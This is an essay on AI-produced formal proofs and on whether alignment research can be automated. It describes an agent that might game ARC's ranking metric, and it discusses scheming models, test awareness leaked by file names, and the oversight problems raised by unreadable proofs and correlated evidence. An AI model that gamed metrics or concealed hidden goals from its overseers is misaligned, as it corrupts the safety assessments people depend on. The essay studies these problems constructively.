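The proof of the Riemann hypothesis received a much more thorough check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis,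 according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

This is close to a situation complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s, in which a weak verifier accepts a claim from a far more powerful prover without having to trust the prover. This approach worked in one day on an argument that nobody had read.

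For this proof, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he replaced a step that fails for whole numbers with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. This is his own account, but it suggests that a person's choice of approach still mattered in November. If OpenAI's claim about single prompts is true, that choice mattered much less for most of the October results.

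### Why theory might be easiest to automate

A developer who asks AI agents for alignment research risks getting work that only looks good. Formal proofs are an exception, because software can check whether each step is valid. Developers could therefore use AI agents for a great deal of theoretical work even if they did not trust them.

Resolution makes a broader version of this argument. It plans to have models do mathematics and run experiments, and to use each to check the other for false progress. It claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. Suppose models produce 100 research ideas, of which 10 are sound. If all the sound ideas and one in five of the bad ones pass an experiment, 28 remain, 10 of them sound. If the researchers also ask for a mathematical argument, and this independently removes four-fifths of the remaining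 bad ideas, about 14 remain, including the same 10.

The second filter is much less useful if both filters can fail for the same reason, such as a poor definition of honesty shared by the experiment and the theorem. Resolution also expects that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides, because its proofs will be about simplified models.

ARC is also automating its research. Its researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance, according to *Returning to ARC*, and the engineer it is hiring will build better tools and secure access to models and computing power. ARC's work suits automation because an agent could write thousands of estimators and a computer could rank them by how they compare with random sampling. But ARC also wants its estimators to be mechanistic, a property it has not managed to define. An agent optimizing only for the ranking might find a cleverer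 way to sample, and a person would have to notice that this wasn't what ARC wanted.

Limited access to the best models is a practical obstacle. When OpenAI published its October results, it had not released the model behind them, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Resolution expects the best models to stay restricted for long periods, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with outsiders who haven't invested heavily in security. University mathematicians may therefore be competing with models they can't use.

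### What the checkers took for granted

Alpöge's proof was easy to certify partly because mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before. Mathlib already contained a definition of Riemann's function and a statement of the hypothesis. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proves a weaker result about the same function. The result's formal statement is nine lines long, and Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for cheating. But on 10 October they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

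In September, OpenAI released a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the two proofs do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but anyone who read the paper to find out why the certified proof works would have been studying a different argument.

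A theorem about alignment would start without any such agreement. To state that a training method produces models that don't deceive their overseers, someone has to define "deceive", and the definition might be nine lines that no expert has tested. A model could then prove the theorem overnight, and every checker would accept the proof even if the definition missed most kinds of deception.

Models drafted and screened the open problems in Levine's repository, and one found the gap in Critch's theorem. Mathematicians can settle whether a problem is well posed, and Lean can check a solution. Nobody has a comparable test for whether the solution would make an AI system safer, so a person needs to review a model's verdict that a problem is "plausibly relevant", and that person may also be wrong.

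Resolution accepts this. It suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. It plans to gather experienced people, let them direct many agents, and collect data that could help models learn better judgement.

That advantage may not last. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspect the model came up with them rather than anyone at OpenAI. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, models can already find good questions in established subjects, though that is easier than defining the basic terms of a new one.

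### Ten papers that count as one

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case against relying on automated research. It assumes that the AI agents aren't secretly working against their developers, and argues that their research could still be catastrophically misleading.

1. Developers need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that their next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
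2. They can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models that someone has deliberately misaligned. Then they must judge what the results imply about the real model and combine many results that share assumptions. People are systematically bad at both tasks.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. They may also make mistakes that no human would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
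4. In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, developers might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned model.
5. Agents therefore have to make these judgements well the first time. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or use a protocol such as debate to divide a judgement into easier ones. Both methods have unsolved problems. In particular, existing protocols can't properly recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

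Combining results is harder than it may seem. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one doubtful theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at about 33%. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to produce papers that depend on the same doubtful theory.

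Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a "crisp" task, one where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Their argument therefore hardly applies to the proof itself, but it applies fully to what the theorem implies about a trained network. It also partly supports the case for theorists, since a safety assessment is simpler when it depends on fewer pieces of evidence, and one strong theorem might replace many experiments. But if a hundred theorems shared a bad definition of an agent, that flaw would undermine them all as evidence, even if Lean had certified every proof.

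The paper doesn't estimate how often serious errors would go unnoticed, and it accepts that human research also contains undetected errors. It gives good reason to test automated research before relying on it, but doesn't show that human research would be safer. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of its authors, later founded Resolution, which cites the paper and still plans to invest heavily in automation. Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time, even with honest agents.

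### Proofs that nobody understands

An unreadable proof is more useful to some alignment programmes than to others. ARIA's gatekeeper needs only a valid certificate, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can follow the reasoning. Agent foundations researchers want to be less confused about agents, so 17 million lines of code would not help them much.

Mathematicians have met the same problem. One expert found the October paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A special case of the Hodge conjecture, which OpenAI claimed to have proved, removed some technical difficulties from the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work, although he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times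 report, also quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who regards mathematics as a way of building and understanding structures as well as proving results. She called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it used structures that people had built.

AI systems may also disprove conjectures that theorists rely on. In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-trusted conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Many results in cryptography need only weaker assumptions and would still hold. But Kosoy's standard calls for conjectures as well supported as those behind cryptography, and anyone who adopts it now has to ask how long a conjecture will stay well supported once AI systems try to disprove it.

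### What a mathematician should work on

The automators' view is discouraging for someone whose main talent is proving hard theorems. Levine's eight problems are precise enough for a person to start on, so they are precise enough to give to a model. If they were typical of the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, its model would have a slightly better than even chance of making progress on at least one. They may be harder or easier than those, but it would be easy to find out, and a mathematician should probably try a model on a problem before spending a year on it. Programmes that select newcomers for mathematical strength may be selecting for the ability that is losing value fastest.

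The same view makes definitions and specifications more valuable, since a good one could now lead to theorems within days. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that aims at short-term performance, which would make it hard to start ambitious projects in a crisis unless people had already organised the work. That is a reason to turn vague questions into checkable targets this year, so that later AI systems have something useful to work on.

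If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the field also needs people to examine what AI systems produce, but the volume could easily overwhelm them. A referee who spent a week on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years, and far fewer people can judge alignment theory than number theory. Mathematicians might therefore do more good by improving checking methods, for example with a debate protocol that can handle correlated evidence, or a theory that predicts when training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

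Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes from a research project that finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing how the agents continue the project with what the researchers did. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team looks for them with AI help. If the second team found nearly all the errors, including mistaken judgements about what a result means, the case for automation would be much stronger.

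An audit of the formal statements in OpenAI's release would be informative too. If experts found that almost all of them matched the intended problems, models could probably be trusted to translate settled mathematics into Lean. A harder test would be to ask models to define deception or a goal, and have experts search for counterexamples. Human theorists would have much less left to do if the models' definitions held up as well as the experts' own.
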